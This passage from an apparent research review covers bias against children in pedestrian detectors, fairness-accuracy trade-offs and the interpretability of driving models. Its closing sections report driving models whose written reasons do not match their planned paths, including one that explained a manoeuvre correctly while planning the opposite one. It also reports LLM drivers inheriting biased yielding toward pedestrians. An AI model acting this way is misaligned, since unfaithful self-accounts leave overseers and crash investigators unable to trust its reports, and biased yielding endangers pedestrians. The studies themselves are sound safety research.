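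Simulation can make it easier to separate the causes. Pathiraja and colleagues used the driving simulator Carla to fill a virtual town with copies of one figure at a time and photograph the same streets in different weather. DETR did worse with small figures than with large ones. Its confidence scores were lower for distant figures, but near the car, its scores for correct detections did not depend on body size. Nearly all of SMIRK's misses of its child figure also occurred far from the car. Both results suggest that size is the cause, but Carla offered only three figures for each body type and SMIRK had only one child figure.

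The largest difference in recall between body sizes fell from 9.45 points in clear air to 3.24 points at 75% of the simulator's maximum fog. This smaller difference did not make children safer, because DETR found fewer people of every size as the fog thickened.

### Pose and hidden limbs

Posture is another possible cause, and Khoshkdahan and colleagues studied it on a much larger scale. They ran eight detectors on images of 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities. The dataset already marked the position of each person's joints, so software could work out whether someone's legs were together or apart and which joints were hidden. These are the average differences in miss rate at a threshold of 0.25:

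| Comparison | Difference in miss rate |
|---|---|
| Legs together and straight, compared with apart or bent | +6.8 points |
| Arms straight, compared with bent | +4.9 points |
| Seen from the side, compared with from behind | +6.3 points |
| Hip, knee or ankle hidden, compared with visible | +21.1 points |
| Shoulder, elbow or wrist hidden, compared with visible | +12.2 points |
| Eye, ear or nose hidden, compared with visible | +4.7 points |

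When the researchers repeated the analysis with only people taller than 110 pixels, every difference by pose kept its direction and most changed little, so size does not explain these differences. The result for people seen from the side is worrying because that is how a driver sees someone crossing the road.

The dataset has no age labels, so the study cannot show how much pose contributes to the gap for children. Its results do cast some doubt on Brandão's suggestion that detectors miss children because they run and play. The detectors found people with their legs apart or bent more easily than people standing still, so running might make children easier to detect. Bending down or sitting on the kerb could still make them harder to detect, but the study did not examine those postures separately.

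Hidden limbs are a more likely contributor to the detection gap between children and adults. A wall half a metre high hides about 29% of a 1.75-metre adult but 45% of a 1.10-metre child, and it hides the lower body, which mattered most for detection. Li and colleagues excluded people who were more than slightly hidden, so their audit does not measure the effect of walls and parked cars, and the gap on a real street could be larger.

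### From research detectors to cars

These audits tested public models, not the detectors in cars on sale. Manufacturers train their own detectors on private data and may already have corrected some of these faults. In Khoshkdahan and colleagues' test, YOLOv12, a newer model with no special training on pedestrians, still missed about one person in five at a threshold of 0.25. *Artificial Intelligence as a Tool for Combating Child Labour* (2026), which describes a surveillance system for detecting children, cites recent studies that found children harder to detect than adults. This evidence is second-hand and does not concern cars, but it suggests that the gap for children persists in newer detectors.

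A car's camera also captures many images of each person. Faster R-CNN missed about 26% of children and 5% of adults in single images, a gap of 21 points. If its misses were independent, it would miss a child in five consecutive images about once in 800 tries and an adult about once in 2.6 million. The gap would shrink to about a tenth of a point, but a child would be roughly 3,000 times as likely as an adult to go undetected. If it missed the same people in every image, the gap would stay at 21 points. Misses tend to repeat, so the actual gap is somewhere between these two values, and an audit would have to follow people through video to measure it.

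These audits also relied on camera images. Brandão points out that many self-driving vehicles use lidar, which measures distance directly and could be less sensitive to lighting and skin tone. However, a child reflects fewer laser points than an adult at the same distance, and lidar training data can be unbalanced too.

The labels on existing images limit what an audit can measure. Only the American dataset in Li and colleagues' study had labels for skin tone, so the study cannot show how well the detectors find darker-skinned people in European cities. The age labels put a toddler and a twelve-year-old in the same group, and there were no labels for disability. FHIBE avoids guesswork by asking people to describe themselves, but it includes nobody under 18, shows most people close to the camera, and cost $10.75 per image to collect, plus about $450,000 in fixed costs.

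Even a detector that worked equally well for all groups would not guarantee equal treatment, because other software decides how the vehicle responds to the people detected. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (2026) tests language models that make driving decisions and reports that they can pick up a bias known in human drivers, who yield less readily to some pedestrians depending on race and gender.

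## Theory and experiments on fairness against accuracy

A detector that misses 25% of children and 10% of adults has a 15-point gap in miss rates between the two groups. In theory, limiting this gap can only make the best achievable detector worse or leave it unchanged. In practice, accuracy and fairness can improve together, usually because the original detector had learned too little about one group. Some methods, however, close the gap by making the detector miss more people it previously found.

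### Why a limit cannot improve the optimum

Training under a fairness requirement means solving this problem:

minimise E(h) over all h in H, subject to |M_c(h) − M_a(h)| ≤ ε

Here H is the set of all detectors that the network can become by changing its parameters. E(h) is the average error of detector h on the training images, M_c(h) and M_a(h) are its miss rates for children and adults, and ε is the largest gap allowed between those rates. The limit can only remove detectors from H, so the minimum training error rises if the limit removes the detector with the lowest error and otherwise stays the same.

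*The cost of fairness in classification* (2017) derives the best classifier under fairness limits of this kind. It compares an estimated probability with a threshold, as an ordinary classifier does, but the threshold varies from case to case. The loss of accuracy depends on how closely the correct answer is aligned with group membership. This alignment can be strong in lending data, where one group may repay more often than another. In pedestrian detection, the correct answer is "person" for every child and every adult, so this source of accuracy loss is absent. Fairness can still reduce accuracy because children are harder to tell from the background.

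The proof assumes that the data, the measure of error and the set of detectors stay the same, and that training finds the best detector. Safety depends on how the detector performs on new images, for which these assumptions often fail.

### When the cost disappears

The simplest case is a group with too few examples in the training data. Suppose a developer adds images of children, and the detector then misses 15% of children instead of 25%, while still missing 10% of adults. If one person in ten is a child, the overall miss rate falls from 11.5% to 10.5%, and the gap between children and adults falls from 15 percentage points to 5. This is consistent with the proof because the data changed. *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* (2019) derives conditions under which deliberately collecting more data eases the trade-off.

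Wrong labels can create a trade-off that does not exist on the road. For example, annotators might overlook 20 of the 100 children in a test because of shadows. If two detectors each find 60 of the 80 labelled children, but one also finds 15 of the other 20, both miss 25% of children according to the labels, and the better detector's 15 extra detections count as false positives. In reality, the better detector misses 25% of all 100 children and the other misses 40%.

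The same 2019 paper proves more generally that there are always ideal data distributions on which one classifier is both the fairest and the most accurate, even though that classifier shows a trade-off on the biased data at hand. *ABCFair* (2024) observed this effect when testing fairness methods on school-performance data with both biased and unbiased labels. As fairness increased, accuracy measured against the biased labels fell, but accuracy measured against the unbiased labels rose. The methods with the best apparent trade-off did worse against the unbiased labels.

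The test population can also differ from the training population. In the earlier retraining example, the first version of the detector missed 10% of adults and 25% of children, and the second, less fair version missed 6% and 35%. If 10% of pedestrians are children, the second version has the lower overall miss rate (8.9% against 11.5%). Outside a school where half of pedestrians are children, its miss rate is higher (20.5% against 17.5%). The two versions have the same overall miss rate when about 29% of pedestrians are children.

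A fairness method has to suit the kind of bias in the data. Wick and colleagues, who called the trade-off a false notion, added increasing amounts of label bias and selection bias to a dataset and found that most fairness-aware models failed under selection bias. *How to be fair?* (2024) re-examines their results and finds that reweighting, which gives some training examples more influence, deals with selection bias but not with wrong labels. Reweighting the children in a dataset would therefore do little for the kinds of children whom annotators overlooked.

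Li and colleagues also dispute the trade-off, because detectors were both fairer and more accurate by day than at night. But the trade-off concerns what happens when a developer changes the detector, whereas their evidence compares two sets of images.

### Five ways to set two thresholds

The invented detector from the first table, with its 900 adults and 100 children, illustrates the choices. Suppose the software can estimate the height of the object in each box, so it can apply different thresholds to child-sized and adult-sized objects. Suppose also that half of the false boxes are child-sized at every threshold, and that one false box in 50 causes false braking.

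| Threshold for children | Threshold for adults | Children missed | Adults missed | Gap | All missed | False boxes | False stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 25 | 90 | 15 points | 115 | 100 | 2 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 15 | 45 | 10 points | 60 | 400 | 8 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 15 | 90 | 5 points | 105 | 250 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 25 | 180 | 5 points | 205 | 60 | about 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 25 | 45 | 20 points | 70 | 250 | 5 |

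Lowering only the children's threshold finds ten more children and adds three false stops. Raising only the adults' threshold gives the same 5-point gap, but it finds no more children and misses 90 more adults. The two changes are equivalent under a requirement that specifies only the gap.

A requirement to maximise accuracy within the permitted gap can favour the worse option, raising the adults' threshold. If a miss and a false box each count as one error, the detector makes 215 errors with both thresholds at 0.5. With a 5-point limit on the gap, the lowest total in the table is 265, from raising the adults' threshold, while lowering the children's threshold gives 355. Lowering the children's threshold gives the lower weighted total only when a miss counts as more than 1.9 false boxes. Any sensible weighting for a car is probably well above that, but standard accuracy scores do not include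 one.

### Levelling down

Levelling down means closing a gap between groups by making the better-served group worse off without helping the other. According to *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023), it is often the optimal way to satisfy a group-fairness measure while maximizing accuracy. Most such measures require equality without specifying how to achieve it, so maximizing accuracy determines how it is achieved. The paper names two exceptions: the search for the best model may fail, or the model may be too simple to treat the groups differently.

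In Li and colleagues' test, Faster R-CNN missed 26.06% of children and 5.24% of adults. Randomly discarding 22% of its correct detections of adults would close this gap, but the system would then miss about 4,060 more of the 19,524 adults in the test without detecting any more children.

In lending and hiring, unlike in pedestrian detection, a positive decision is not always correct. Some applicants cannot repay a loan, and a job given to one person is not available to another. Fairness researchers therefore distinguish equal approval rates for all applicants from equal approval rates for qualified applicants. Li and colleagues point out that the two measures give identical values in pedestrian detection, since everyone in the test is someone the car should detect.

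Detecting an adult also doesn't prevent the system from detecting a child. The groups compete only indirectly, for the developer's money, the network's capacity and the number of false stops that drivers will tolerate. Levelling down may spare the car's occupants some false stops, but it doesn't make any pedestrian safer.

### What to demand instead

Suppose the developer can accept at most 250 false boxes, which rules out using a threshold of 0.3 for everyone. The best row of the table then depends on which of the competing demands the developer puts first.

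A developer can equalize miss rates by lowering the children's detection threshold or by raising the adults'. Equality alone gives no reason to prefer lowering the children's, even though raising the adults' means missing more adults without detecting more children. People who want equal miss rates argue that pedestrians share the road without choosing the detector, so nobody should bear more of its risk because of age or skin tone. A gap in miss rates is also a useful warning that a developer may have neglected a group.

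Min-max fairness means making the outcome for the worst-served group as good as possible. It favours lowering the children's threshold, which reduces the highest group miss rate from 25% to 15%. Levelling down cannot improve this score, but the score can still be gamed. Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) note in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* that a classifier that always answers "yes" has a perfect true positive rate for every group. A car using such a classifier would brake for everything, so min-max fairness needs a limit on false positives. It can also require large sacrifices from everyone else for a tiny gain to the worst-served group.

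If every miss is equally likely to kill, minimizing casualties means lowering the threshold for adults rather than children. Either change produces 250 false boxes, but lowering the adults' threshold finds 45 more adults, while lowering the children's finds only ten more children, because there are more adults. Lowering the children's threshold is better only if missing one child counts as worse than missing 4.5 adults. The objection is that this calculation can always favor the larger group, however badly the detector serves the smaller one.

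A minimum standard for each group avoids the worst of these results. If no group's miss rate may exceed 20%, lowering the children's threshold is the only option that meets the standard and stays within the limit on false boxes. Someone still has to justify the 20%, and a developer may stop improving once every group is below it. A minimum standard still suits road safety best, because a developer can meet it only by detecting enough people in each group. The developer can then choose the passing detector that minimises total casualties, and investigate any remaining gap between groups without making a smaller gap the goal.

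### Levelling down in vision experiments

Fairness methods in computer vision have caused levelling down in practice. Zietlow and colleagues tested published methods on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, by training networks to recognise attributes such as eyeglasses. The methods included showing the network more examples of rare groups, penalising unequal error rates, and removing information about gender from its internal features. On average over 13 attributes, every one of these published methods made the network less accurate for both men and women than the same kind of network trained without it. The measured gap between the groups shrank because the better-served group lost more accuracy.

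Their explanation starts from three sources of error in each group: noise in the labels (N), the model's inability to fit the data (B), and the extra error on new images because the training set was limited (V). For groups A and B, the gap on new images is

gap = |(N_A + B_A + V_A) − (N_B + B_B + V_B)| ≈ |V_A − V_B|

The approximation holds because N and B are near zero. N measures disagreement between labels, and most image datasets keep only one label per image, so it has nothing to measure. B is small because a large network can fit its training images almost perfectly. It then makes almost no training errors on either group, so a limit on the training gap has nothing to correct. The gap on new images comes from V, which better or more varied data can reduce. A penalty can disturb training enough to raise every group's error rate, which also brings the rates closer together.

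Under this explanation, a model that is undertrained on one group can improve for that group without getting worse for anyone else. Once it reaches the limit of what its data, network and camera allow, it can find more people in one group only by missing more people in another or raising more false alarms.

Zietlow and colleagues' method, g-SMOTE, generates new training photographs by blending similar ones. With 10,000 original images and a slightly undertrained model, it raised accuracy for the worse-served gender from 85.68% to 85.91% and overall accuracy from 89.41% to 89.58%. But the gap in true positive rates grew from 23.2 to 24.7 percentage points, so the change would have failed a test based on the gap alone.

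They then divided people into four groups, by gender and by whether they had the attribute, and generated extra images for whichever group had the lowest accuracy. With 160,000 images, accuracy for the worst-served group rose from 61.7% to 68.1% while overall accuracy fell from 87.4% to 85.8%, which is arguably a good trade-off.

These results do not transfer directly to driving. In the comparison over 13 attributes, g-SMOTE raised accuracy but lowered the true positive rate. A pedestrian detector that changed in this way would be more accurate overall but miss more people. The assumption that B is near zero is also doubtful for street images, because a distant child may cover too few pixels to be recognised.

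### Reweighting

*Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* includes one of the few controlled fairness experiments on pedestrian detection. The training images contained about 3.5 times as many lighter-skinned as darker-skinned people. The researchers multiplied the penalty for errors on darker-skinned people by 1, 2, 3, 5 or 10 and trained Faster R-CNN ten times at each setting. Tripling the penalty raised average precision at a strict overlap threshold from 53.5% to 58.3% for darker-skinned people and from 59.8% to 63.4% for lighter-skinned people, so the gap narrowed only from 6.3 to 5.1 percentage points.

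Scores rose for both groups, so the original detector was not at its limit. But fairness may not be the reason for the gain. Only people who were large in the image had skin-tone labels, and only they were scored in the test. Giving some of them more weight may simply have trained the detector to draw better boxes around large figures. Tripling the penalty for a random selection of large figures would have tested this. The researchers also estimate that, because the test included only 100 darker-skinned people, a single model's score for this group could be off by 17 points.

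Reweighting can also move errors from one group to another. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, simulated 3,000 datasets, each with 10,000 imaginary patients and a condition that was more common in one group. They used a standard method that gives each combination of group g and outcome y the weight

w = P(g) × P(y) / P(g and y)

These weights make group and outcome unrelated in the training data, which shifts the model's predictions for each group towards the average rate of the condition. When the group with more cases made up 20% of the patients, the gap in miss rates between the groups fell from 10.3 to 2.1 percentage points. About three-quarters of this improvement came from missing more cases in the smaller group, whose miss rate rose from 30.7% to 36.8%. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points, so it did not reveal the problem.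 The changes went in the same direction for all six types of model tested, including a small neural network.

Two differences can explain why the simulation's result contrasts with that of the pedestrian experiment. The main model in the simulation had the same mathematical form as the process that generated the data, and it had 7,000 training cases, so it was already close to its best possible performance and could do little more than trade some errors for others. The weights also differed, because the pedestrian experiment raised the penalty for one group without changing how often "person" was the right answer. Applying the medical method to child-sized and adult-sized boxes could lower the scores of real adults if adult-sized boxes contain a person more often.

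### Adding data on the rare group

Targeted data avoid some of these problems because they give the detector new information. *Diffusion Dataset Generation* (2023) describes earlier work on a "Precarious Pedestrian" dataset, which combined simulated and real images of rare situations. Simulation can supply scenes that real datasets often lack, such as children playing in the street. Training on the combined data reduced the miss rate by 24% compared with the baselines. This suggests that the detectors had been undertrained on unusual scenes, but an overall miss rate cannot show whether detection improved more for children than for adults.

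*Analyzing and Mitigating Bias for Vulnerable Road Users* (2025) reports similar results for whole classes of road user, namely pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, who are under-represented in driving data. A combination of altered copies of images, resampling and higher penalties for serious errors raised an average overlap score from 71.3% to 75.6% for a conventional network and from 74.9% to 79.2% for a vision transformer, a newer design. These averages don't show whether the score fell for any class.

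Detectors can miss vulnerable pedestrians even after training on a dataset that contains many of them. In *No Pedestrian Left Behind*, Gamal Aly and ElAarag (2026) trained five detectors on images labelled to identify children, elderly people and disabled people, for use in traffic signals that give slow walkers more time. The best detector, YOLOv12, missed about 26% of these people in single images, though it may have detected some of them and put them in the wrong category. We cannot tell how much the special data helped, because there is no comparison of results before and after this training.

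In a cleaner test from medical imaging, *BenchX* (2026) compares a tumour-detection network trained on real scans alone with the same network trained on real scans plus synthetic tumours. The researchers could generate tumours for a chosen sex, age and type of scan to fill gaps in the data. Sensitivity, the share of tumours found, rose in every reported subgroup. This fits an undertrained model, since rare groups improved without reducing sensitivity for the others.

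*Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (2026) suggests that the order of training matters. The network was first trained on balanced synthetic images, then fine-tuned on a small set of real ones at a tenth of the earlier learning rate. The paper reports that synthetic images could replace labelled images of minority patients at a ratio of 100 to 1 without loss of accuracy or fairness. The ratio may be much less favourable for street scenes, which are more varied than medical scans.

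### Training for the worst-served group

Min-max fairness can also guide the training itself. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) minimises the error of whichever group is doing worst, instead of the average error. After each step, it multiplies the weight q of each group g by a factor that grows with that group's error:

new q_g ∝ old q_g × exp(η × error_g)

The number η controls how fast the weights change. Suppose children and adults start with equal weights, their errors are 0.6 and 0.2, and η is 1. After one step, children have 60% of the weight. If the errors stayed the same, children would have 98% after ten steps, and the detector would learn almost nothing about adults.

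*Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification* (2026) describes such a collapse as a known failure on small datasets and adds a penalty that pulls the weights back towards equality. One of its groups, women with a particular lung cancer, had only five training examples, and giving so few examples more weight mainly encourages a network to memorise them.

Memorising is a problem for larger groups too. As Zietlow and colleagues noted, a big network can reach almost zero training error for every group and still fail on new images. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) explains the usual remedies, stopping training early and penalising large parameter values. With these, Group DRO reportedly does much better than ordinary training for the worst-served group on standard image tests. But Group DRO needs a group label for every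 training and validation example, and collecting labels for skin tone or disability is expensive and legally sensitive.

Newer methods weaken that requirement. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) reports better accuracy for the worst-served group with complete, partial or no group labels, while average accuracy stayed high. In *Toward Calibrated, Fair, and accurate Deepfake Detection*, Brown and Russell (2026) adjust an existing detector's scores without using demographic labels. This raised the lowest group accuracy and maintained or improved overall accuracy. Neither result concerns pedestrians, and a child 50 metres away takes up much less of an image than the faces in deepfake detection.

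### A fairness penalty in person detection

Wasif, Moore and Cho (2025), in *RESFL*, tested more directly how a fairness penalty affects a person detector's accuracy. They trained a version of YOLOv8 on the FACET photographs by federated learning, in which several parties train on their own images and share only changes to the model. Their method gives more influence to parties whose models' uncertainty is similar across skin tones, and hides personal attributes to protect privacy.

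Compared with ordinary federated training, mean average precision rose from 63.8% to 66.5%, and the gap in detection rates between skin tones fell from 23.6 to 19.6 percentage points. The baseline could therefore be improved on both measures. But a second fairness measure, based on the ratio between the best- and worst-served groups, became slightly worse, going from 0.216 to 0.229. A competing method reached a higher precision of 70.1% but did even worse on this second fairness measure.

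Wasif and colleagues also varied the weight of the fairness penalty while holding a strong privacy setting fixed:

| Weight of fairness penalty | Mean average precision | Gap in detection rates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.6% | 28.5 points |
| 0.01 | 60.6% | 34.6 points |
| 0.1 | 62.5% | 26.3 points |
| 1 | 59.5% | 25.1 points |

Accuracy and fairness both improved from 0 to 0.1, although not steadily. From 0.1 to 1, the detector's precision fell by 3 points while the gap narrowed by about 1 point. This is roughly what the theory predicts for a model that starts with room to improve and then reaches its limit. But each row averages only three training runs, and the privacy setting may have affected the pattern.

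In a driving simulator, the same method reached a limit that no penalty could remove. Precision fell from 46% in clear air to 17% in the thickest fog, and an unfairness score that combines both measures rose from 0.24 to 0.50. Wasif and colleagues attribute this to the physical limit that severe fog places on detection, since it hides small and dark objects first.

### Which kind of gap children face

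Undertraining and an inherent limit could both contribute to the detection gap between children and adults. Brandão suggests that the best detectors may have overfitted to datasets full of adults, leaving them undertrained on children. If the main cause is children's size and varied postures, more images of children would help only up to a point.

A developer can find out which explanation matters more by measuring the detector's errors on its training images separately for each group. If the detector misses 2% of the children in its training images and 25% of those in new images, it generalises poorly, and more varied images of children should help. If it misses 22% in the training images and 25% in new ones, it cannot recognise many of the children even after training on them, and the developer needs a larger network, a sharper camera or another sensor.

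Retraining the same detector with 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 children in the training data would be more conclusive. A miss rate that kept falling would indicate undertraining, while one that levelled off would indicate a limit. No published experiment appears to have done this with children in real driving images, so it remains unknown what closing the largest gap found by the audits would require.

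## Experiments on what interpretability costs and whether it reveals faults

A developer whose detector misses too many children can look for the reason by switching to an inherently interpretable, or readable, detector or by applying post-hoc explanations to an ordinary one. A readable detector might be less accurate. A post-hoc explanation doesn't affect accuracy, but it is only useful if it helps people find faults. In image classification, the best readable models are now about as accurate as opaque ones, at least in their developers' own tests. Explanations, including the written reasons that some new driving models give for their actions, have a weaker record of exposing faults.

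### Three ways to build a readable vision model

A concept bottleneck scores named concepts in a first stage and chooses an answer from those scores alone in a second. In *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025), the second stage stores a list of expected concepts for each class and picks the class whose list is closest to the scores. Here is an invented example, in which a parked car hides a child's legs:

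| | Head | Torso | Legs | Wheels | Total difference from the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores for the image | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | |
| Expected for "pedestrian" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Expected for "background" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.8 |

The model classifies the child as a pedestrian, but only narrowly. The legs account for 0.9 of the total difference of 1.4, so an engineer can see why the model nearly missed the child. The engineer can't see why the legs scored only 0.1, because the first stage is opaque.

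A prototype network compares parts of the image with stored examples, usually patches of training images, and bases its answer on how similar they are. Engineers can look through the stored examples before the car goes on sale. If none shows a child, the detector may be relying on children's resemblance to adults to detect them.

B-cos networks change the arithmetic inside the network. An ordinary unit multiplies its inputs x by its weights w and adds up the results, which gives ‖w‖ ‖x‖ cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two lists of numbers. *COMIX* (2025) describes the B-cos version:

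output = ‖w‖ ‖x‖ × |cos θ|^B × sign(cos θ)

If cos θ is 0.9 for one input and 0.3 for another of the same length, an ordinary unit responds three times as strongly to the first. A unit with B = 2 responds nine times as strongly, because it squares the cosines to 0.81 and 0.09. Training therefore pushes the weights to resemble the inputs that matter. For any single image, the whole network is equivalent to one weighted sum of the pixels, and engineers can display those weights as a picture. The picture is faithful to the calculation, which a post-hoc heat map may not be. However, the weights differ for every image, so each picture is only a local explanation.

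### Accuracy on image classification

*Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) notes that a concept bottleneck often lowers accuracy, because the model's second stage can use only what the concepts capture. Some developers have recovered part of the lost accuracy by adding a side channel, a set of unnamed numbers that bypasses the concepts, but this makes the model harder to interpret because nobody can tell what those numbers contributed. The paper instead keeps the bottleneck intact and uses an opaque model as a teacher for the second stage.

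The accuracy loss can disappear with a teacher of this kind. *AnyBottle* (2026) reports a bottleneck that matched or exceeded its opaque teacher's accuracy on six image datasets without hand-labelled concepts. The teacher was weak on one of the six datasets, so matching it there is less impressive.

Prototype networks have done at least as well. *OPAL* (2026) compares one with ConvNeXt-Tiny, the opaque network it builds on, on five datasets whose classes look very similar. The prototype version's average accuracy was about 1.6 percentage points higher than the opaque network's 88.8%. Prototype versions matched or beat their opaque counterparts in 39 of 45 combinations of network and dataset, and their largest loss was 1 point. The other interpretable models in the comparison did not consistently beat ConvNeXt-Tiny, so this result depends on the particular design.

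The gain suggests that readability need not reduce accuracy much. It does not show that readability itself improves accuracy, because the prototype version has a different training objective, and an opaque network might benefit from some of the same changes.

The evidence for B-cos networks is less specific. *COMIX* describes their accuracy as competitive on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, but gives no figure. *B-cosification* (2024) describes how to convert existing trained networks into B-cos networks, which should spare developers from training one from scratch.

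None of these experiments tested pedestrian detection. In most classification tests, the model chooses a label for a photograph with one clear subject. A detector also has to find the subject, which may be a child 50 metres away who covers too few pixels to show separate legs. Average accuracy can also barely change when accuracy falls for a small group such as children. To find out how much performance a pedestrian detector loses by being readable, developers would have to train a readable and an opaque detector on the same street images and compare their miss rates for each group at the same number of false positives.

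### The argument from many good models

Rudin, who disputes the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, argues that many different models often fit the same data almost equally well. The larger this set is, the more likely it is to include a readable model. Suppose 1,000 quite different models fit the data well, and one model in 200 is readable. If readability has nothing to do with fit, the chance that at least one of the good models is readable is

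1 − 0.995^1000 ≈ 99%

If only one model in a million is readable, the chance falls to 0.1%. The argument therefore depends on how rare readable models are, which differs greatly between tabular data and images.

For tables, the evidence is good. Marcinkevičs and Vogt describe a study by Caruana and colleagues that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia with an additive model:

score = Σ sⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ sⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ)

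Each sⱼ is a curve showing the effect of one input, such as age, and each sⱼₖ is a small grid showing the joint effect of two. The model performed about as well as opaque ones, and doctors could check it curve by curve. It also exposed a dangerous pattern in which patients with asthma appeared to be at lower risk because hospitals had treated them more intensively.

Additive models also make it easier to search for faults that testing has missed. Wei and colleagues show that when a model has no joint effects, engineers can find its most extreme output by maximising each curve separately. With 20 inputs that can each take ten values, this requires 200 calculations instead of 10²⁰.

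An additive model of raw pixels would be useless to a reader. An image of 640 by 640 pixels has 409,600 positions and about 84 billion pairs of positions. If a child in the image moves slightly to the left, almost every pixel value changes but the right answer stays the same. The accurate readable image models avoid this problem by using an opaque network to compute the concepts or features first. They are evidence that good models with a readable last stage exist, which is a weaker claim than the one Rudin's argument supports for tabular data.

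Models that score equally well can also differ in safety. In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) trained several versions of a driving model and scored each on simulated drives.

| What the model had | Driving score |
|---|---|
| Camera images, the car's motion and route, and written reasoning | 92.4 |
| The same without written reasoning | 92.6 |
| The car's motion and route only | 92.5 |
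| Camera images and written reasoning only | 79.2 |

The third model could not see its surroundings, yet it scored as well as the first. The score covers three seconds, during which most cars keep moving much as before, so a model can do well by extending the car's recent motion. The score alone therefore gives no reason to reject a model that nobody would put in a car.

### Driving models that explain themselves

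Some driving models produce readable information before they output an action. Older ones, such as UniAD, output detected objects and a lane map. Newer vision-language-action models write one or more sentences about the scene, such as "slow down for the pedestrian at the crossing", and output a path for the car.

The comparison by Song and colleagues suggests that written reasoning makes no difference, but their test is poorly suited to detecting a benefit because a model can pass it without visual input. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), which describes an NVIDIA model, reports a gain that was larger in difficult scenes. In those scenes, the model's planned path was on average 0.868 metres from the path a human driver took, compared with 0.994 metres for a model of the same size trained only to output paths. In 75 difficult simulated scenarios, the car left the road in 11% instead of 17%. The distance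 driven between close encounters for which the car was to blame hardly changed, at 0.87 km compared with 0.86 km.

*Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (Wagner, Taş and colleagues, 2026) compared models in rare situations such as accidents and road closures, scoring them from 0 for a crash to 10 for driving like an expert. UniAD scored 3.29, and the best reasoning model, Alpamayo 2, scored 5.06. However, these models also differ in size and training data, and AutoVLA, another reasoning model, scored only 3.13.

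A more careful experiment separates the effect of learning to write reasons from the effect of using them while driving. *TacitVLA* (Lu, You and colleagues, 2026) trained the same model in three ways and tested it in 441 simulated scenes.

| Version | Driving score | Scenes with an at-fault collision | Delay before acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never learned to write reasons | 46.4% | 6.9% | 127 ms |
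| Writes its reasons, then acts on them | 52.3% | 5.5% | 269 ms |
| Learned to write reasons, but acts without them | 52.5% | 6.7% | 127 ms |

Learning to write reasons raised the score by about 6 points. Reading those reasons before acting did not raise the score further, and it more than doubled the delay. It may have prevented a few collisions, since the collision rate was 5.5% rather than 6.7%, a difference of about five scenes.

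This result is good for performance but bad for interpretability. A developer can train the model on written reasons, then turn the writing off and keep the benefit. The model could still write reasons while the car is moving, but its action would not depend on them.

One compromise is to have a model write out its reasons only when they are needed. *Cognitive Dual-Process Planning for Autonomous Driving with Structured Scene Knowledge* (2026) tested a model that reasoned only in complex scenes. It chose the right plan in 80.1% of cases, compared with 77.9% for a model that always reasoned and 73.9% for one that never did. The paper suggests that long reasoning in a simple scene can lead a model to react to a danger that does not exist. But the advantage over constant reasoning is only 13 of 574 scenes, which could be chance. The 17% reduction in average delay is more dependable.

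### Whether the car does what the text says

Written reasons help a crash investigator only if they reflect why the car acted as it did. At a minimum, the text must agree with the planned path, and Wagner and colleagues tested whether it does. Their software extracted the steering and speed actions stated in the text and compared them with the path. Depending on the model, every stated action matched in only 3% to 50% of scenes. For Alpamayo 2, the model that drove best, the figure was 14%.

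This is a strict measure because the software compares four actions and counts a single mismatch as a failure. Alpamayo 2 matched 56% of individual actions. If its matches were independent, all four would match about 10% of the time.

Agreement also does not prove that the text influenced the path. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) points out that a model can produce both the text and the path from the same visual features, without either affecting the other. Testing for a link requires changing the text. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026), Manalu, Wazir and colleagues replaced a model's reasons with opposite ones, for example changing "stop for the pedestrian" to "the path is clear". They then compared the resulting change in the path with the change caused by blanking the cameras.

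The largest effect was in Alpamayo-1.5, whose path moved about a fifth as far as it did without camera images, but blanking the cameras is an extreme comparison. The end of the path moved by about two metres, so the text has some influence on this model. Removing the text affected AutoVLA and a fourth model, ORION, more than changing its meaning did.

Agreement between a model's text and its path does not show that the text determines the path. AutoVLA's path went the stated way in 187 of the 202 scenes where its text described a move left or right, yet most changes to the meaning of the text hardly affected the path. Alpamayo-1.5 went the stated way in only 71 of 155 scenes, which is no better than chance. The measure may explain part of this poor result, because a car that edges left on a road that curves right still ends up further to the right.

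The written reasons did depend on what was in the images. When Manalu and colleagues digitally removed an object that a model had given as its reason, such as a stopped truck, the model no longer mentioned it. Written reasons may therefore indicate fairly well which objects the model detected, even when they are poor explanations of its driving.

Song and colleagues found a more worrying mismatch between a model's stated reasons and its planned manoeuvre. They mirrored the record of the car's recent sideways movement, so that a drift to the left looked like a drift to the right, but did not change the camera images. In every case they inspected, the model still gave correct reasons for the original manoeuvre but planned the opposite one. An investigator who read only the text would conclude that the model had interpreted the scene correctly and would have no explanation for the turn.

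A model's general understanding of causes is not a reliable guide to its driving either. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on which objects affected the car and what would happen if one of them changed. Accuracy on these questions correlated at −0.1 with error in the planned path. With only 13 models, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.6 and 0.5, so the result does not rule out a relationship. The paper's experiment with swapped reasons covered a single scene.

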